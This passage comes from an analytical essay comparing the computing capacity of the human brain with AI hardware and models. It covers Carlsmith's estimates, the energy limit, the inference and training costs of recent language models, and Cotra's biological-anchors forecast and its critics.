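A model also has to work out when each neuron fires. Synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one, but a simulation may have to update each neuron every millisecond, whether or not it has received any input. A simple spiking model takes 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which describes the currents across a neuron's membrane, takes about 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks matching the brain's performance doesn't require that much detail. He adds up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, which Drexler leaves out, and doubts that other kinds of signalling add much.

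The range depends heavily on counting synapse updates only when spikes arrive. Updating every synapse each millisecond would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. However, recordings suggest that the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons may follow only about ten underlying variables, in which case modelling each neuron separately wastes most of the computation. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower estimates stronger overall.

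### Could one neuron need a deep network?

The most striking evidence for a far higher figure comes from Beniaguev and colleagues (2020), who trained a network to imitate a detailed computer model of one large cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers to predict the model's spikes and voltage accurately. Carlsmith calculates that it uses about 10 million multiply-adds per millisecond of activity, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. At that rate, 10^11 neurons would require 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which gives an R of 5 × 10^-7.

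The difficulty of modelling the neuron came from its dendrites, the branches on which it receives inputs. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the effects of NMDA receptors, one type of receptor on the dendrites, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

They describe the size of their network as an upper bound and think a much smaller one might do the same job. Multiplying by 10^11 also makes the total too high, because most of the brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with comparatively few synapses. Counting only the 10 to 20 billion neurons of the cortex would reduce the total to 2–4 × 10^20, which is still very large.

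Carlsmith's more basic reply is that predicting a system can take far more computation than the system itself could perform. For example, predicting a hurricane may require a supercomputer, even though nobody could use a hurricane as one. Beniaguev and colleagues propose a test that would avoid this problem by teaching a living neuron a task that their network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron learned the task, that would be strong evidence that simple models leave out most of what neurons compute.

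Dario Amodei, who advised Carlsmith's project, gave a reason to expect dendrites to require less computation. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and passes the sum through one nonlinear operation that takes 10 FLOP, the total is 1,010 FLOP. Splitting the inputs among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear operation, raises the total only to 1,120. Because dendrites form a tree, there can't be more such operations than inputs, so the total can rise at most about elevenfold. But this limit applies to a model that already processes every input at every step. Carlsmith's estimate counts only spikes, and he accepts that computing hundreds of branches every millisecond could multiply it by 100 or more.

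### The limit set by energy

Physics offers a ceiling that doesn't depend on how neurons work. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most

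20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

If each FLOP erases at least one bit, the ceiling is about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, so R can't be below roughly 10^-7. This bound is too loose to exclude even the figure from Beniaguev and colleagues. Sandberg's 2016 limit of 1.6 × 10^22 is higher because he used an energy per bit less than half what the formula gives at body temperature.

Neurons probably operate far below the ceiling. One study that Carlsmith cites found that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the minimum energy for the information they handle. If this held throughout the brain, the brain would process very roughly 10^14 to 10^17 bits a second, which is close to the range estimated by counting spikes. The agreement is only suggestive, because bits and FLOP are different units.

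Carlsmith doesn't consider the limit conclusive, because it applies to the brain itself, and a digital computer might need more operations than the limit allows to imitate the brain. He still thinks this is unlikely, partly because his other methods give lower estimates.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and puts the chance of needing more than 10^21 below 10%. In Drexler's terms, R is probably at least 1. This supports the claim that a 1 PFLOP/s machine equals or exceeds the brain, but with much less confidence than Drexler expresses, and it doesn't establish a tenfold advantage. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and warns that those who agreed to talk may have leaned towards lower numbers.

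### Simulating a brain and matching its performance

Published estimates of the brain's computing capacity run from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*. Much of this spread exists because people have estimated different things. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain, and their answer depends on how much detail the emulation includes.

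| What the emulation tracks | FLOP/s | R |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of populations of neurons | 10^15 | 1 |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10^18 | 10^-3 |
| Electrical behaviour within neurons | 10^22 | 10^-7 |

Drexler makes these conversions himself, and also gives an R of 0.1 for Ray Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16. Kurzweil got that number by counting 10^14 connections, each able to act about every five milliseconds. At the firing rates Carlsmith considers realistic, the same count gives 10^13 to 10^14, which raises R to between 10 and 100. Drexler doesn't mention Kurzweil's functional estimates, including one of 10^14 based on software that locates sounds (R = 10) and one of 10^15 based on a simulation of part of the cerebellum (R = 1).

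Carlsmith uses a computer chip to show how misleading a low-level count can be. NVIDIA's V100, the processor in Drexler's reference machine, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 clock cycles a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high.

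Sandberg and Bostrom's lower rows could be too high for the same reason, if the goal is only to do what a brain does. An estimate can also be too low, because a model that leaves out something essential won't perform the task at any speed. Biologists have had a wiring map of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of conditions. A lack of computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle.

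### Memory

These estimates concern speed, but a machine also needs enough memory to store its knowledge. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, assumes that each of the brain's 10^14 synapses holds about one byte, for a total of 10^14 bytes, or 100,000 GB. Sandberg considered a byte per synapse about right. Other estimates that Carlsmith lists go as low as a quarter of a bit per synapse, which would make the total about 3,000 GB. Moravec's total is nearly 800 times the DGX Spark's 128 GB, and the lowest is more than 20 times. Drexler's exclusion of long-term learning doesn't remove the problem, because a brain that has stopped forming memories still uses the ones it has.

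Drexler's use of ratios addresses only the related problem of bandwidth. It worked tolerably for translation, where R was still 16 when calculated from the actual time Google's servers took, but may work less well for the whole brain. AI Impacts estimated how fast the brain moves signals between its parts and converted this to FLOP/s using the ratio of communication to arithmetic in eight supercomputers. This gave about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or an R between 0.1 and 0.003, though AI Impacts had not investigated whether brains share that ratio.

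Drexler's method can also be applied to memory capacity, by dividing the share of the brain a task uses by the share of the machine's memory it needs. Deep Speech 2's 100 million parameters take up 0.2 GB as 16-bit numbers, or 0.16% of a DGX Spark's memory. Drexler assigns speech recognition 0.1% of the brain, so R is about 0.6 for memory, compared with 140 for arithmetic. Google's translation network has roughly 200 million parameters and takes up 0.3% of the memory. Drexler assigns translation 1% of the brain, so R is about 3, compared with 100 for arithmetic. On these figures, all the brain's skills together would need 40 to 200 GB, hundreds of times less than a byte per synapse implies, but the machine's large advantage in arithmetic almost disappears for memory.

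A shortage of memory limits the variety of work a machine can do more than it limits the amount. 1 PFLOP/s provides enough arithmetic for Deep Speech 2 to transcribe about 140,000 conversations at once, all using the same 0.2 GB of parameters. But 140,000 different tasks, each with its own 0.2 GB of parameters, would need 28,000 GB of memory.

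## Evidence from large language models and the cost of training

The tasks Drexler compared in 2019 were all narrow. When he revisited the report in 2023, he argued that large language models strengthen his conclusion because they extend the comparison to tasks that look much more like thinking. He did not calculate R for a language model, but some developers now publish enough about their models for anyone to do so.

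### The cost of a conversation

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. An English word averages about one and a third tokens. For each token, every parameter in use takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters.

"Active" matters because many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They still need enough memory to hold all their parameters, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that DeepSeek R1, a model from 2025, has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token. It therefore needs about 74 GFLOP per token.

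Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) uses human speeds of about 2.5 words a second for speech and 4 for reading. The reading speed is a little over five tokens a second. At five tokens a second, R1 needs 0.37 TFLOP/s, which gives a parity share of about 0.04%.

Newer models give similar results. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, which activates 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, activates 104 billion of 2.8 trillion, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). The main model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) activates 23 billion. At five tokens a second, the three models' parity shares range from 0.02% to 0.1%.

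The share of the brain that conversation uses is still a guess. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggests in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that at least about 10% of the cortex mainly stores knowledge that a language model also has, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip. If conversation used 10% of the brain, R would be between about 100 and 400. Storing knowledge is different from using it, so the share in use in any given second could be much smaller, but it would have to fall below 0.1% before Kimi K3's R dropped to 1.

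These models are also much more capable than the systems in Drexler's examples. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported that the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in overall intelligence, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reported that Moonshot had released a larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by late November 2026.

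Leading American laboratories don't publish the sizes of their best models, and the comparison table in *K2-Horizon* leaves the active parameter counts of closed models blank. The calculation therefore uses models somewhat behind the frontier. DeepSeek estimated that it trailed the frontier in reasoning by three to six months.

### The cost of a day's work

Conversation at reading speed is an easy test for the machine, because models get their best results when they work as agents, using tools and checking their work over many steps. In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that AI systems were about to be able to do tasks that take a person a day. The best models now often finish software tasks of that length or longer.

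Suppose an agent uses ten million tokens on a job that would take a person eight hours. Spread over those eight hours, that is about 350 tokens a second. The ten million figure is only an illustration, since usage varies enormously between jobs.

| Model | Active parameters | GFLOP per token | Parity share at 5 tokens a second | Parity share at 10 million tokens in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
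| K2-Horizon | 23 billion | 46 | 0.02% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | 74 | 0.04% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 98 | 0.05% | 3.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 208 | 0.10% | 7.2% |

The agent needs about 70 times as much computing as the conversation, or roughly 0.03 PFLOP/s for V4-Pro. But its task also takes up a much larger share of the brain, and that share is easier to guess than the unknown fraction that labels photographs. A day of skilled work probably uses a good part of the capacity a brain can apply to any one task. R is between 1.4 and 6 if the share is 10%, and between 14 and 60 if it is the whole brain.

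This is better evidence for Drexler's claim than the 2019 comparisons because it depends less on estimating what share of the brain a task uses, though it depends more on the token count. With a task share of 10%, V4-Pro's R falls to 1 at about 29 million tokens. Model size matters as much. A closed model with a trillion active parameters would need 0.7 PFLOP/s for the same ten million tokens, so R would be only 1.4 even if the job used a person's whole brain.

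The models also don't do everything a person does. K2-Horizon comes close to some closed models on tasks that involve tools and many steps, but its developers report room for improvement in web browsing and open-ended tasks. V4-Pro trails a leading closed model in tests of general knowledge. Neither controls a body while it works. DeepSeek lists "online learning", in which a model would keep learning while in use, among its subjects for future research. The lack of online learning doesn't change R, which leaves out long-term learning, but it would matter to an employer.

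### Hidden reasoning, long contexts and idle chips

Many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and users often see little or none of it. If V4-Pro wrote 20 hidden tokens for every visible one, its parity share in conversation would rise from 0.05% to about 1%. Longer reasoning can also make up for a smaller model. DeepSeek's V4-Flash has only 13 billion active parameters but matches V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when given a larger thinking budget, so a fair comparison has to include the number of tokens as well as the number of parameters.

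The two-FLOP rule also leaves out the computation needed to look back over earlier text. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) puts this at about 4 × context length × width FLOP per layer for each new token, where width is the number of values that represent each token. In a hypothetical model with 60 layers and a width of 7,000, looking back over a million tokens would take 1.7 TFLOP for each new token, 17 times as much as V4-Pro's parameters need. To reduce this computation, V4-Pro compresses the earlier text, and with a million tokens of context it needs 27% as much computation per token as DeepSeek's previous model.

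Some token counts instead overstate the computing because they treat every repeated input as new work. An agent may send the same instructions and files to the model hundreds of times, but the system can store and reuse the results of processing them.

Idle hardware is a bigger problem for R. To write one token, a processor has to fetch all the active parameters from memory. For V4-Pro, these take up about 25 GB at 4 bits each. The whole model is six times too large for a DGX Spark's memory, but even if it fitted, the machine could fetch the active parameters only 11 times a second. A single conversation at five tokens a second would take up 45% of the machine's time while using 0.05% of its rated arithmetic capacity. Measured by machine time, R would be about 0.2 for a task share of 10%.

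Operators get around this by handling many conversations together, so that one fetch serves several of them. The high values of R therefore apply only to a machine with many jobs to process at once. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* gives Kimi K3's measured output speed as 33 tokens a second. At that speed, writing ten million tokens one after another would take 84 hours. An agent can finish in eight hours only if it mostly reads, which models do many tokens at a time, or if it splits the work among several copies.

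### How long training takes

Drexler also argued that machines can learn quickly by human standards. He put the training of his image and speech systems at about 10 exaFLOP each and the translation system at about 1,000. At 1 PFLOP/s,

10^19 ÷ 10^15 = 10^4 seconds, or about 3 hours, and

10^21 ÷ 10^15 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days.

Drexler's estimates of "hours" and "weeks" are therefore about right if the machine runs at its full rated speed. At a third of that speed, which is more realistic, training for translation would take five weeks, compared with the years a child needs to learn the same skills.

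The comparison looks very different for language models. Training on a token costs about three times as much as processing it, because the step that works out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much computing as the forward calculation. V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its first and main stage of training took about

6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 10^25 FLOP.

Drexler's reference machine would need about 300 years to do this. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take it more than 3,000 years.

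Drexler expected that learning algorithms on a 1 PFLOP/s machine could "rapidly learn task domains of substantial scope". This has turned out to be wrong for general language models, at least with current methods. His point that developers can use more than one machine holds up better. He cited evidence that developers can spread training across processors more efficiently as tasks become more complex. Ten thousand 1 PFLOP/s machines running at full speed would finish V4-Pro's main training in 11 days.

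### Sharing the cost among copies

Drexler's main answer to the amount of computing that training requires is that developers train a model once and can then run any number of copies. When use is heavy, training does add little to the total computing. V4-Pro's training took about as much computing as ten million of the eight-hour jobs described above. A million agents doing one such job a day, 250 days a year, would use 25 times that amount in their first year, so training would add only 4%.

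Spreading the cost of training across many copies does not make the first copy available sooner. Developers who replace their models every few months have less time to spread that cost, and spreading it matters less for a skill that few people need.

High training costs make a hardware overhang more likely in one respect, because anyone who can afford to train a model already owns enough machines to run it on a large scale. A cluster that could do V4-Pro's main training in 60 days could then do the arithmetic for about 55,000 agents working at human pace.

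People need far less computing to learn than AI models do, relative to the computing they use in later work. Byrnes estimates that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computing of one year of that engineer's work. For AI, he quotes an estimate of several hundred million by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. With the agent figures used here, the ratio for V4-Pro is about 40,000, which is far below Karnofsky's estimate but 2,000 times the human ratio.

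Much of the difference comes from data. Someone who read four words a second through every waking hour for 20 years would read about 2 billion tokens, and V4-Pro trained on 15,000 times as many. The comparison makes the model look a little less efficient than it is, because the model learns many languages and trades while a person learns a few. It also leaves out everything people see and do, and whatever evolution built into their brains.

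Drexler acknowledged that the training methods of 2019 required enormous amounts of data. He expected that requirement to fall because people can learn from single examples, and he thought software with broad human abilities would "almost by definition" have to do the same. Models can now learn a new task from an example in their instructions, but training still requires a lot of data because developers gave them that ability by training them on trillions of tokens.

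One possible explanation for the gap, which Byrnes mentions without endorsing, is that the most efficient amount of learning for a brain the size of a human's might be millions of years, far longer than people live.

### From brain capacity to a forecast

Cotra's report shows what can follow from a brain estimate when training is the main concern. She wanted to know when developers could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. She started with a central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, which corresponds to an R of 1, and assumed that the model would need ten times as much, or 10^16. From the ratio of computing to parameters in existing networks, she estimated that it would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. The training requirement is then

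training FLOP = F × H × KP^α.

F is the computation the model uses per second of human-speed thought. H is the "effective horizon", roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change has improved the model. KP^α is the number of these stretches that training requires, which grows with the parameter count, P. The horizon is perhaps a second for learning to write grammatical sentences, but could be years for skills whose results take that long to appear. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

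This calculation covers three of her six "biological anchors", one each for short, medium and long horizons. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, explains the other three in its guide to the report. The table gives Cotra's median requirements for 2020 and shows roughly how they would change if R were 100, assuming that the experience needed grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

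| Anchor | Basis | Training FLOP, R = 1 | Training FLOP, R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 10^26 |
| Neural network, short to long horizon | A model scaled from the brain's FLOP/s | 10^31 to 10^38 | 10^27 to 10^34 |
| Genome | About as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^31 |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10^41 |

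The neural-network requirements fall 10,000-fold because a smaller brain estimate shrinks the model and the amount of experience it needs. If experience grew more slowly, as the 0.8th power of the parameter count, they would fall 4,000-fold. The evolution anchor doesn't change, because it depends on other animals' nervous systems. (Alexander's 2026 article gives it as 10^45.)

A lifetime of computation at 10^15 FLOP/s is 10^24 FLOP. Cotra's median is much higher, partly because she gave less weight to the possibility that very small amounts of computation would be enough. V4-Pro's main training run already used ten times the 10^24 figure. If R is 100, a lifetime takes 10^22 FLOP, and the run used a thousand times as much. Lower estimates of the brain's computation, which favor Drexler's claim about running AI, therefore make machine learning look less efficient compared with human learning.

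Even large cuts in the computing requirement have a modest effect on the forecast date. Alexander reports that in Cotra's model, effective computing, which combines hardware with better algorithms, grows about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold cut in the requirement brings the date forward by about seven years, and a 100-fold cut by less than four. Her forecast centred on the 2050s, so an R of 100 would move it to the 2040s at the earliest.

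### What the critics got right

The step from brain to model was easy to criticize. In a 2022 essay, *Biological Anchors*, Alexander describes how Cotra compared AI systems with animals of similar computing power, such as a honeybee and a program that plays StarCraft. He asked what the two were supposed to be equally impressive at: "Winning multiplayer online games? Stinging people?" In *Open Thread 422*, in 2026, he passed on another criticism from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had also compared dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons had little to do with the state of AI in 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

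Her figure of 10^16 FLOP/s now looks high for much of the work she discussed. She thought that models with short horizons could take over customer service, research assistance and some programming. V4-Pro can attempt all of these, and in the agent example it used about 1/300 of 10^16 FLOP/s. This doesn't prove her estimate wrong, since a transformative model would presumably have to do more, but it does favour an R above 1.

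Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, made a more basic objection in 2021. He argued that brains and AI programs use computation so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the amount the other needs. According to Alexander, he also expected some new method to make the whole calculation obsolete, just as people couldn't build an aeroplane in 1900 but could by 1920.

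This objection weakens Cotra's forecast more than it weakens Drexler's claim. Drexler compares the brain with software that already works, so he doesn't have to predict how anyone will find it. Yudkowsky also expects the hardware requirement to be very low. Byrnes quotes him as saying he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity could eventually fit general intelligence onto a home computer from 1995, which is far slower than 1 PFLOP/s.

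In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific weaknesses that critics had raised but still found the method useful for setting limits on when transformative AI might arrive. That is a reasonable use, though the limits are only as reliable as the growth rates used to set them.

Alexander finds that Cotra predicted the growth in spending and the fall in the price of computing fairly well, but underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. She assumed they would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the real figure was about 200%. Effective computing grew 10.7-fold a year. She had based her estimate for algorithms mainly on one study of image classifiers, and had said that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Another analyst, John Crox, put the newer numbers into an updated version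 of the model and got a date of 2030.

Alexander also found that dropping every anchor except the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the forecast. At recent growth rates, the 10,000-fold cut that comes with an R of 100 would bring the date forward by only about four years.
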